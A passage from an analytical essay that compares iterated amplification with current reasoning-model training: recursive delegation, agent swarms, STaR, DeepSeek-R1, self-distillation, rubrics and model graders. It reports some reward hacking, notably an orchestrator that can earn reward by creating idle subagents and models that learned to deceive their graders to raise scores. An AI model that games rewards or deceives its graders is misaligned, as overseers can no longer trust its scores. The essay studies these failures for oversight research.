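so that looking again at the visible part reveals nothing more. In an ordinary chain of thought Π(x) is simply x, because the model reads everything. In the recursive design, Π(x) is the local context of the current subproblem, and only the answer goes back to the level above.

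Zhang and colleagues tested their system with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the pieces. They also varied the depth of recursion. At depth 0 the root can run code but cannot call other models. At depth 1 it can also call ordinary models, and at greater depths those models can themselves run code and call other models. BrowseComp-Plus requires finding facts across 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires classifying nearly every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries. The table gives the scores in per cent, with the open model Qwen3-Coder in the last column.

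| | BrowseComp-Plus (GPT-5) | OOLONG (GPT-5) | OOLONG-Pairs (GPT-5) | OOLONG (Qwen3-Coder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 |
| Depth 0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 |
| Depth 1 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 |
| Depth 2 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 |
| Depth 3 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 |

Much of the improvement comes from searching the input with code rather than from delegation. The documents in BrowseComp-Plus run to between 6 and 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 can read at once, so the model alone scored zero. Searching them with code raised the score to 88 per cent, and calling other models added at most four points. On OOLONG, code without calls made GPT-5 worse, because classifying the entries requires reading each one. Adding calls raised the score by 20 points, and further depth added little. Scores on OOLONG-Pairs kept improving up to depth 3,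 though that benchmark has only 20 questions. A run at that depth cost an average of $0.39, against $0.16 for GPT-5 alone.

Qwen3-Coder got worse beyond depth 1 on OOLONG. It often made coding errors, and deeper recursion gave it more chances to make them. Zhang and colleagues also had to add a warning to its instructions against making too many calls, because without it the model made thousands on basic tasks. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduced the main experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reported redundant calls, long delays and very high token use.

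Another experiment suggests how much H's guidance might help. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent alone and 50.6 per cent as a recursive model. When Zhang and colleagues gave the recursive model hints on how to split the problems, it solved 65.6 per cent. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 scored 26.0 per cent alone, 5.6 per cent when it had to find its own way of splitting them, and 32.0 per cent with the hints. The model could evidently carry out a good decomposition that it had not found itself. However, the hints were general advice in the prompt, whereas H made decisions about each question.

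### Training a model to direct others

The root in these experiments mostly followed written instructions. Moonshot, by contrast, trained Kimi K2.5 to delegate, in a setup it calls an agent swarm. An orchestrator, the model in charge, creates subagents, assigns each a role and a task, and combines their results. The subagents work in parallel with separate memories and return only what is relevant to the task. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, identifies Kimi K2.5 as the only industrial system in its collection whose developer had publicly disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

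During this training only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. If everything learned at once, it would be hard to tell who deserved credit, because a correct final answer does not mean that every subagent did good work. The orchestrator receives the reward

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf measures the quality of the final result. Without r_parallel, which rewards creating subagents, the orchestrator tends to do all the work itself. But r_parallel also invites reward hacking, since the orchestrator can earn it by creating subagents with nothing useful to do. The r_finish term counters this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so that in the end only the final result counts.

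Moonshot also limits "critical steps", which it counts by adding the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 40, the stage counts as 41 critical steps, not 63. The orchestrator therefore does best by dividing the work into parts of similar length. Neither the reward nor the limit depends on whether a person could understand the division or check the parts.

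The swarm raised Kimi K2.5's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, from 60.6 to 78.4 per cent. According to Kimi's launch page, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100. But a single agent reached 74.9 per cent when the system cleared the agent's history each time its memory filled up. Most of the 17.8-point gain was therefore available without delegation, and the swarm added only 3.5 points more. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, the swarm raised the score from 72.7 to 79.0 per cent and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. Memory may explain part of the higher score here too, because any task that overflowed the single agent's memory counted as a failure.

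Kimi K2.5 can run up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, and the survey reports limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. A person could read the messages between the orchestrator and its subagents, but following every step of a large run would take a lot of work. Subagents in such systems also sometimes see more than their own part of the task. *AOrchestra* (2026), which also creates subagents as it runs, includes the original question in their instructions "for reference". This helps a subagent understand its task, but it gives up the isolation that Christiano wanted for security.

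How well delegation works depends heavily on the model in charge. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds, including maths problems, web research and finding the cause of a system failure. The orchestrators could not use tools or solve the tasks themselves, and had to choose subagents from a common pool. With GPT-5.4 as orchestrator the average score was 50.5, about double the 24.4 that the best model from the pool scored alone. With the weakest orchestrator, Qwen3-30b-a3b, the average was 25.2, barely higher than that model's score. *SwarmBench* did not test GPT-5.4 alone, so its results cannot show whether delegation beats a single strong model.

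On five of SwarmBench's eight kinds of task, more expensive runs did not reliably score higher. The model that graded the orchestrators' work rated them worse at combining results than at dividing or assigning tasks. In the 2018 proposal, combining the answers was also the step where H made value judgements. SwarmBench tested only whether orchestrators could combine results into a complete and coherent answer, which is a simpler requirement.

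### Does amplification need a person?

A defender of the broad sense can point out that Christiano did not consider the human essential. He thought it fairly likely that iterated amplification would start from a simple "core" of corrigible reasoning instead of a person. Hubinger defines amplification as a person answering a question with access to a model, but notes that it does not always require a human. The 2018 experiments involved no human, and according to the paper, a sufficiently capable X might eventually choose the subquestions as well. On this view, a model that directs other models is a later stage of the same plan.

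But each of these substitutes was meant to preserve something that people had chosen. H' imitated H's decisions, and the core of corrigible reasoning would have been included because it was corrigible. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator instead learned to divide tasks in whatever way led to good scores. Christiano and colleagues had considered this possibility too, and wrote that with an external measure of quality, an AI could search for the decomposition that worked best without needing a human to propose one. Human decomposition was for cases without such a measure, where it set the standard for a good answer. Kimi's agent swarm has the structure of the 2018 algorithm, but the way it divides tasks no longer sets that standard.

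The broad sense also excludes very little. If anything that makes a model more capable is amplification, then a search engine or a calculator qualifies, and to say that reasoning models use amplification means only that extra help improves their answers. A more useful question, which comes from Christiano's induction, is whether amplification keeps a safe model safe. This question applies to all five methods. For a long chain of thought, the question is whether a model that is trustworthy when it answers at once is still trustworthy after 36,000 tokens of reasoning. The experiments described here measured accuracy, cost and speed, so they don't answer this question.

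Delegation at least leaves an obvious place for a person to take part. Someone could review the orchestrator's plan before the subagents start, or decide how to combine their findings when the choice depends on values. K2.6 includes a research preview called Claw Groups, which lets people join in the coordination.

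## Is training a model on its own reasoning the distillation step?

Christiano and colleagues used ordinary supervised learning to train X to predict the amplified system's answer A to a question Q. This amounts to minimising

L = −log p(A | Q)

where p(A | Q) is the probability that X gives to the answer after reading only the question. The subquestions do not appear in the formula, so X does not learn to write them out. X therefore stays cheap to run, and H can afford to consult many copies of it in the next round.

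Reasoning models also train on text they produced with extra computation. Whether this is the distillation step depends on what they learn to reproduce and on whether the trained model then produces better training text.

### Three practices with one name

A model can learn to match what it achieves with more time, more attempts or outside help. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a model M with such help, and describes the basic scheme as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). Each improvement in M also improves Amp(M), which gives M a better target for the next round of training.

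A small model can also learn to copy a large one, usually because the developer wants a cheaper product. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions that anyone can download. This doesn't improve the large model, so it doesn't lead to another round.

Finally, a company can train its model on a competitor's outputs. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) cited a report by the AI company Anthropic that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic judged the exchanges to be attempts at distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that a copier can get a model's core abilities without its safety measures. The practice is hard to distinguish from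 normal development. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia distilled much of its recent Nemotron series from Chinese models with downloadable weights.

Training a model to copy a larger model or a competitor's model passes on abilities that another model already has. To keep improving as Christiano described, a model would have to learn from its own amplified output.

### STaR

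An early method of this kind for language models was the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, tried on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It needs a large set of questions with known answers, but only about ten worked examples of reasoning. Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and writes a rationale and an answer for every question.
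2. The system keeps the rationales that led to the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the system shows it the right answer and asks for a rationale that leads there. It keeps the ones that succeed, and removes the hint.
4. The original GPT-J trains on everything kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes step 4 as standard supervised fine-tuning. With r for the rationale, the quantity to minimise is

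L = −log p(r, A | Q)

averaged over the examples that the system kept. The one difference from the 2018 loss is the r. X learned to skip the working, while GPT-J learned to write it out.

Writing out the reasoning improved accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, STaR reached 72.5 per cent, 12.5 points more than a model trained to give the answer directly and close to the 73.0 per cent of a model thirty times as large. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, it reached 89.5 per cent after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3 per cent for a model trained on 10,000 sums without working.

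Step 3 includes hints because the loop otherwise stops improving once the model fails to solve any new questions. The hints are also a form of amplification, since a model can explain more when it knows the answer. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model writes a justification for that choice, then trains on it as though it had reached the answer without the hint. Iterated amplification has no equivalent, because it is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows in advance.

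### DeepSeek-R1 and its 800,000 samples

The Chinese company DeepSeek used the same idea on a much larger scale, and described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained R1-Zero, starting from a base model called DeepSeek-V3-Base and using only reinforcement learning. For each question q the model writes a group of 16 outputs, and fixed rules give each output a reward r, mainly for a correct final answer. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each output with the rest of its group:

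Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, and that only correctness counts. Each correct output gets an advantage Aᵢ of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training then maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·D_KL

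where ρᵢ is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The clipping limits how far one batch can move the model, and the last term penalises drifting away from a reference version.

R1-Zero rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in stages:

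1. It trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style.
2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model attempt a large set of problems several times each, and kept only correct attempts. It also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.
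4. It went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it on this collection, together with material on writing, translation and other general tasks.
5. It finished with more reinforcement learning, which now also covered helpfulness and harmlessness.

The collection in step 4 had 804,745 samples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning samples. Maths made up 395,285 and code 211,129. The maths samples averaged 6,094 tokens.

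Steps 3 and 4 are a clear case of distillation, and they close the loop because step 5 started from the resulting model. The base model learned to imitate filtered outputs from a model that had itself been trained from that base. It then scored 78.1 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 74.0 per cent for the model it imitated, though on a test of 30 problems that is a difference of only about one problem. As in STaR, the student learned the whole chain of reasoning along with the answer.

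DeepSeek also used the same 800,000 samples to train six small models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, without reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead gave a model of that size more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it reached 47.0 per cent. Copying clearly worked better for a small model. This training used the same data and loss as step 4 and differed only in the choice of student, but it did not close the loop because R1 did not learn from anything these models wrote.

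R1's reasoning is not purely its own. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately add synthetic data when training the base model, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo's loop more literally. It had the model break answers into smaller parts, used a second network to guide a tree search through them, trained both networks on the results, and repeated. The search improved answers when the model was in use, but repeated training on its results did not keep improving the model. Text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and the guiding network was hard to train. A much simpler form of amplification worked, in which the model made many attempts and a checker picked out the correct ones.

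### Reinforcement learning as distillation

R1-Zero had no separate imitation step, but its training can still be read as distillation. The argument is already in *STaR*. Let J be the model's average score when a correct output o earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and let s be the share of its outputs that are correct. For a single question, the direction in which training should move the model's parameters is

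∇J = s · E₊[∇ log p(o | q)]

where E₊ is the average over correct outputs only. Apart from the factor s, this is the direction that supervised learning would take if it trained the model on its own correct outputs. The teacher in this reading is the model together with the checker, trying again until an attempt passes. If the model is right a quarter of the time, this teacher needs four attempts on average but always ends with a correct answer. Training moves the model towards getting there in one.

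This saves computation, which fits Christiano's description of distillation as learning to do, with less computation, what a larger system does. But training removes the need for repeated attempts while making each attempt longer. As R1-Zero's outputs grew, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. When DeepSeek raised the limit on output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in the run, both length and accuracy jumped.

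The longer outputs mean the next round takes more computation. If H asks three subquestions and each answer takes 6,000 tokens of reasoning, the copies of X write 18,000 tokens before H can combine the answers. The 2018 model answered in a few symbols, no matter how many rounds of training it had been through.

The reading also has trouble accounting for how GRPO makes wrong outputs less likely. Imitation has no counterpart to this, since examples of only good answers don't show the model which bad ones to avoid.

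A defender of the comparison could reply that the length of the output is a detail. Christiano and colleagues let X find its own procedure, and a model from 2025 carries out part of that procedure in writing. If accuracy rises while the limit on length stays fixed, the model is still learning to do more with the same computation. I think this reply is right about the bare amplify-and-distil loop, which only needs the student to get better with a given amount of computation. But the two steps still differ, because a distilled model answers without the reasoning, while a model trained on its own reasoning depends on it. That dependence could help with oversight, because it leaves a text for people to read, but only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

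### Grading every token

Reinforcement learning gives the model very little information per attempt. If a student gets "21" for a sum and the answer is wrong, the reward does not show which step went wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published by an American AI company in October 2025, describes a method that does. The student writes an answer in its own way, and a stronger teacher model then works out how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The penalty for a token x is

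log π_student(x) − log π_teacher(x)

and the student trains by reinforcement learning with the negative of this penalty as the advantage. If the student gave a token a probability of 50 per cent and the teacher would have given it 5 per cent, the penalty is about 2.3. If they agree, it is zero. The average penalty is called the reverse KL divergence, and it falls to zero when the student behaves exactly like the teacher.

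In one example, the correct answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan is zero, because they melt, but the student treated it as arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalized the tokens that began each wrong line of thought. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

The method usually trains a small model to imitate a large one, but Thinking Machines Lab also used it to train a model to imitate a later version of itself. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher's performance in fewer than 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. The lab concludes that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, and that a model can learn the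 strategy quickly once it has been found.

That matches the division of labour in iterated amplification, but it is not enough for repeated improvement, which also requires something to make the teacher better than the student. Here the teacher had trained for longer but used no extra computation on each question, so the student could only match it. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own unselected outputs, with a teacher no better than the student, the model got worse at following instructions.

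One way to supply the improvement is on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with access to something that the student cannot see. In the standard version, as *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes it, the teacher is a frozen copy that also reads the reference solution. It does not write a solution of its own, but only assesses the student's. *VASPO* (2026) gives the loss as the average over the T tokens of the student's answer of

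D(q_t ‖ p_t)

where p_t is the student's prediction of the next token, q_t is the prediction of the copy that has seen the solution, and D measures how far apart they are. The structure is very close to Hubinger's: M learns to do alone what M does with help. But the help is an answer key, as it was in STaR's third step.

Some versions don't need an answer key. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists several kinds of help, including the model's own most frequent answer over many attempts. A loop built on that answer needs no outside standard, which was also true of iterated amplification. However, the model's most frequent answer would then be the standard, with no human judgement involved.

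Self-distillation can also harm reasoning models. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on three sets of competition mathematics problems. Training the models to match copies of themselves given extra information lowered their accuracy by up to 17 per cent in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 70 per cent to about 58, for example.

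Other researchers use distillation to shorten reasoning, which is closer to distillation's original purpose. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) combines on-policy distillation with a procedure that sorts questions by difficulty. It also describes another method, which compares a teacher's predictions when instructed to reason lightly with its predictions when instructed to reason heavily. These methods aim to make reasoning concise, whereas Christiano's step would have removed it from the output altogether.

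### Deep Cogito

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company, says it uses iterated distillation and amplification. It introduced its first models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, in *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025). The company started from existing Llama and Qwen models and repeated two steps. The amplification step uses more computation to reach a better answer, using methods the company compares to chains of thought, checking answers and sampling several responses. The distillation step trains the model to keep the improved ability without the extra computation.

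Of the developers discussed here, Deep Cogito comes closest to the original aim of distillation. It kept the reasoning in its first models fairly short, partly because short chains are easier to distil. In *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), it says that a model should be able to guess the result of its own reasoning without carrying it out. It trained three of the four new models mainly to improve the answers they give without reasoning, which is what the 2018 loss rewards. It also says that ordinary distillation from a teacher does not help with this if the chains of thought are left out. It says it needed a different approach, which it does not describe.

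Deep Cogito intended the fourth model, with 671 billion parameters, to improve both with and without reasoning. During distillation, the model received a training signal about the reasoning itself as well as the final answer, to discourage digressions. The company reports that it matched the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 with reasoning chains 60 per cent shorter, and that training all eight of the company's models cost under $3.5 million.

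In a footnote to the first announcement, Deep Cogito makes the more important claim that its method works in all domains, not only in checkable ones such as code and mathematics. If so, it would address the problem for which Christiano proposed iterated amplification. But Deep Cogito does not explain what makes one answer better than another outside those checkable domains. It lists checking answers as an example of amplification, and someone or something has to check an essay or a policy proposal. In 2018 that was H's job. Deep Cogito does not say in either announcement whether a person or a model does it now, so outsiders cannot assess the claim.

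Deep Cogito also calls the method "an alignment strategy which is not upper bounded by overseer intelligence". Christiano planned to keep the overseer ahead of the model. Deep Cogito reverses this by presenting the overseer as a limit to escape, and expects ability to depend increasingly on computation instead. In its second announcement, the company acknowledges that developers will need reliable ways to supervise systems much smarter than people, but it offers none and no longer uses the word "alignment".

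The company measured the models' ability. The first announcement reports standard benchmarks, including tests of how well the models use software tools, and the second adds the length of the reasoning and the cost of training. Neither reports a test of whether the models are honest, accept correction or stay safe from one round to the next, which is the evidence that matters for a method offered as an alignment strategy.

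The benchmarks do not isolate the effect of the loop. Deep Cogito compared its models with other companies' models of similar size, which had different training data. To show that the loop was responsible for the results, Deep Cogito would have had to train the same starting model on the same questions without the loop.

### Models that set their own exercises

STaR and R1 trained on questions that people had collected. Ornith (2026), the developer of an open model family called Ornith-1.5, has the model produce the questions too. People supply an environment or a body of code and general instructions about the type of task. The model then proposes a task slightly harder than those it has already solved. It also writes a scaffold, which contains the instructions, the tools, a way of dividing the problem and a procedure for evaluating solutions. Finally, it makes several attempts at the task,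 and GRPO updates the model. A proposed task earns the reward

R = V × D × N

Here V measures whether the task is valid, for example whether good solutions pass and clearly bad ones fail. N measures novelty, and is close to zero for a near-copy of an earlier task. D measures difficulty by the share p of attempts that succeed:

D = exp(−(p − 0.2)² / 2σ²)

D is highest when the model solves the task 20 per cent of the time, and the constant σ sets how quickly it falls off on either side. With σ at 0.2, a task that the model solves 60 per cent of the time has a D of only 0.14. A task therefore loses value as the model gets better at it, and the model has to propose something harder. Because the three terms are multiplied, a task that fails on any one of them scores zero.

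The largest Ornith-1.5 model scored 86.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.0. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Ornith scored 56.0 and Opus scored 59.0. These scores show that the finished model is strong, but they don't measure how much of its strength came from the tasks it set itself.

The loop assembles the training questions, a job that Christiano and colleagues had left to a designer. In their scheme, though, H's way of dividing problems determined which easier questions X had to learn. Ornith-1.5 chooses questions by how often it succeeds at them, and a way of dividing a problem counts as good if it leads to successful attempts.

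*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) would count this as self-improvement, which it defines as a repeated cycle that runs without continuing human annotation or correction. The cycle can use outside teachers and checkers as long as it is automatic. The 2018 algorithm would not qualify with a real person as H, because H had to keep supplying new decompositions, which also set the standard for a good answer. Ornith-1.5 instead has the model write much of the test that decides whether its own solutions succeed, and uses a separate reward to make those tests faithful to the task and hard to cheat.

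## What took the place of human judgement as the training signal?

Expert iteration and iterated amplification follow nearly the same cycle. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference is "the lack of an external objective" in iterated amplification. X, the model being trained, has to learn what counts as a good answer from how H, the human overseer, splits questions and combines answers. The 2018 paper contrasts this with first writing down a reward function and then training a capable agent to maximise it.

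RLVR specifies the reward before training. An answer key or unit tests score every attempt, as the rules of Go score every game. By the 2018 paper's criterion, STaR and DeepSeek-R1 are therefore expert iteration applied to text.

People still choose the problems for RLVR and write the answer keys and tests, but they do this before training starts, and only for questions that somebody can already answer or that a program can check. This restriction doesn't prevent models from exceeding human ability in mathematics, because a proof checker can verify a proof that no person could have found. But it does rule out comparing two transport plans, which was the kind of task Christiano had in mind.

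Yang and colleagues give two reasons for moving away from human supervision. Expert labels are expensive, and people's feedback may stop being informative once a model is about as capable as they are. Christiano also started from the second worry. He proposed making the person a better judge by having copies of the model help them, whereas the self-improvement methods that Yang and colleagues survey automate the judging.

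### A checker and a vote

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and a model picks the right one 40 per cent of the time. It makes five independent attempts. A perfect checker finds a right answer unless all five attempts are wrong, so its chance of success is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

A majority vote succeeds only if at least three of the five are right, which has a probability of

10·0.4³·0.6² + 5·0.4⁴·0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

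The model and the amount of computation are the same in both cases, but the teacher is more accurate than the model with the checker and less accurate with the vote. Suppose training makes the model match its teacher exactly in every round. Its accuracy on this question then rises from 40 per cent to 92 and then almost 100 with the checker, but falls from 40 per cent to 32, then 19, then 5 with the vote.

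The vote reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often. If the model had started at 60 per cent, the same procedure would have taken it to 68, 81 and 95. On a mixed set of questions, training on votes can therefore raise average accuracy while making the model more certain of its mistakes.

Iterated amplification has no checker either, so it relies on H's method to keep it from failing as the vote does. Suppose H splits the question into two easier ones, each of which the model gets right 90 per cent of the time. If the final answer is right when both subanswers are, it is right 81 per cent of the time. This gives the model a much better target than its own 40 per cent, even though H has no answer key, because a model can be wrong about a whole question but right about its parts.

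This only works if H splits the question soundly. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program split the questions, so the splits were sound by construction. If a person left out an important consideration, X would learn to leave it out too, and there would be no lost game to reveal the mistake.

### Answers that are hard to check

Even in mathematics, checking an answer can require judgement. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* deals with problems whose answers are equations, sets or matrices, which can be written correctly in many forms. A program that compares expressions by fixed rules may reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the answer key. The researchers collected 168 cases in which one such program, math-verify, disagreed with OpenAI's model o3, and compared both with human labels. o3 was right in 94 per cent of these disagreements, which explains why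 the researchers used a language model as the checker when they trained on these problems. The objective is still external, because the checker only has to decide whether an answer matches the key.

Other tasks have a reference answer but no usable test for a match. Two good proofs of a theorem may have hardly a sentence in common. One solution is to reward reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable:

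r = log p(a* | q, c)

where q is the question, c is the model's chain of thought and a* is the reference answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried this and several variants on small models, using a collection of proofs and a set of general instructions.

The logarithm turned out to be essential. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters started with a perplexity of 3.62 on the proofs, which means it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 3.62 equally likely tokens at each step. It therefore gave each token of the reference proof a typical probability of about 28 per cent, and a whole 100-token proof a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶. A reward equal to the raw probability is practically zero whatever the model writes beforehand, and training on it left perplexity at 3.62. Training on the logarithm reduced perplexity to 3.04.

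Ordinary supervised training on the reference answers, without any chain of thought, also reached 3.04, so by this measure the reasoning added nothing. The method also cannot reward an answer for being better than the reference, because the reward depends only on how probable the reference becomes. The judgement of the person who wrote the reference therefore limits what a model can learn from the reward.

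### Written principles

People can also write down a general standard and have a model apply it, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022). The model answers a request, criticises its answer according to a principle from a list, rewrites it, and is then trained on the revision. In a later stage, a model compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices train a preference model that supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. These choices replaced human labels of which answers were less harmful, but people still labelled which were more helpful.

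In Constitutional AI, criticising and rewriting an answer is the amplification, and training on the result is the distillation. It has no answer key, and people decide what counts as an improvement, so in these respects it is closer to iterated amplification than RLVR is.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in 2024, applies a similar idea to reasoning models. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy, and reasons about how the policy applies before it answers. A grading model that is also given the policy selects the good responses. OpenAI then trains the first model on these responses with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the policy. Reinforcement learning follows, again with a grader that is given the policy. In Hubinger's terms, M learns to do alone what it does with the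 policy in its prompt.

The grader in these methods does not have to be stronger than the model it trains, because it can refer to the text, and judging an answer against a principle is often easier than writing a good answer. But the text does not improve from one round to the next, while H becomes more capable with better copies of X to consult.

A written principle also leaves most of the judging to the model. In the example of the two flats, H decided that saving twenty-five minutes each way mattered more to the family than £90 a month. A principle such as "consider the interests of everyone in the household" does not settle that question, so the model has to, and it may weigh money against time differently from the people who wrote the principle.

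H' was also a model standing in for a person, but it learned from thousands of H's actual decisions, and H kept supplying new ones as X improved. People who write a constitution have some of the same influence because they can revise it when they see bad results, but they do this much less often and without going through individual cases.

### Rubrics

A rubric is more specific than a principle, because it lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about chest pain. A rubric might give 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 3 for asking what medicines they take, and 2 for using plain language. A model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the points it earns:

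R = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer that mentions the ambulance in plain language but does not ask about medicines earns 0.7.

The rubric applies decomposition to marking by replacing the hard question "Is this a good answer?" with three easier ones and a rule for combining them. If a doctor chooses the criteria and weights, the standard comes from how a person divided the question and combined the answers, as it did in 2018.

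However, H could do more than the author of a rubric, because H reads each subanswer before deciding what to ask next and can follow up on something unexpected. The doctor who writes a rubric has to think of everything in advance, so an answer that gives dangerous advice about aspirin loses no points if the rubric does not mention aspirin. Developers can also have a model write the rubric, in which case no person chooses the weights.

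### Models as graders

A grader can also work without an explicit list of criteria. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared graders that reason before scoring with graders that score immediately. To evaluate both, they treated the judgements of gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as correct. This model scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores and then supplied the rewards for training other models.

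The graders that reasoned first learned in two stages. They imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the score from gpt-oss-120b and ŝ is the grader's prediction. A prediction of 7 when the right score is 9 earns about 0.95, and the largest possible error earns 0. Learning to grade had thus become a task with an answer key.

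After training, reasoning and non-reasoning graders did almost equally well on a fixed set of test answers. The results were very different when Liu and colleagues used them to train other models. Models trained with non-reasoning graders, which scored answers immediately, earned ever higher rewards while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. A Llama model trained with a reasoning grader half its size, at 4 billion parameters, came to score very highly with gpt-oss-120b. A non-reasoning grader of 14 billion parameters had failed to achieve this. Giving the non-reasoning graders rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not fix the problem. Letting the reasoning graders think for longer improved the results further.

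This supports one part of Christiano's plan, since a small grader with more time to think supervised a larger model better than a big grader without that time. But Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the grader as to train the model, whereas Christiano had given 20 per cent as an example of an acceptable overhead. The trained models had also learned to deceive their graders, including ones much stronger than themselves, so their high scores did not show that their answers were good.

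The reasoning graders also depended on a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone was not enough and that the graders needed to imitate that model's reasoning. A company training the most capable model has no stronger one to imitate. Christiano's amplified overseer was meant to get around this problem.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes a way to train a grader without relying on a stronger one. A language model first learns to grade through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It then compares several answers to the same question, and its comparisons become the reward for the model in training. A grader trained on that model's own answers worked better than the larger gpt-oss-120b, which was only prompted. The researchers also report better results than with a conventional reward model or a rule-based checker, including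 on instruction-following tasks without checkable answers.

The grader therefore does not have to be the largest model available, but it does need a training signal. This method uses verifiable rewards one step earlier, to train the grader. When developers then apply the grader to questions without known answers, they are relying on its skill at checkable questions to carry over.

### Can a model judge research proposals?

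Judging research proposals is a good test of whether that skill carries over, because nobody can look up which proposal is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two safety proposals is better.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. These four discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had given scores at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs.

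The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time. Someone guessing at random on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance, and the other models were not distinguishable from it at all. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agentic ability.

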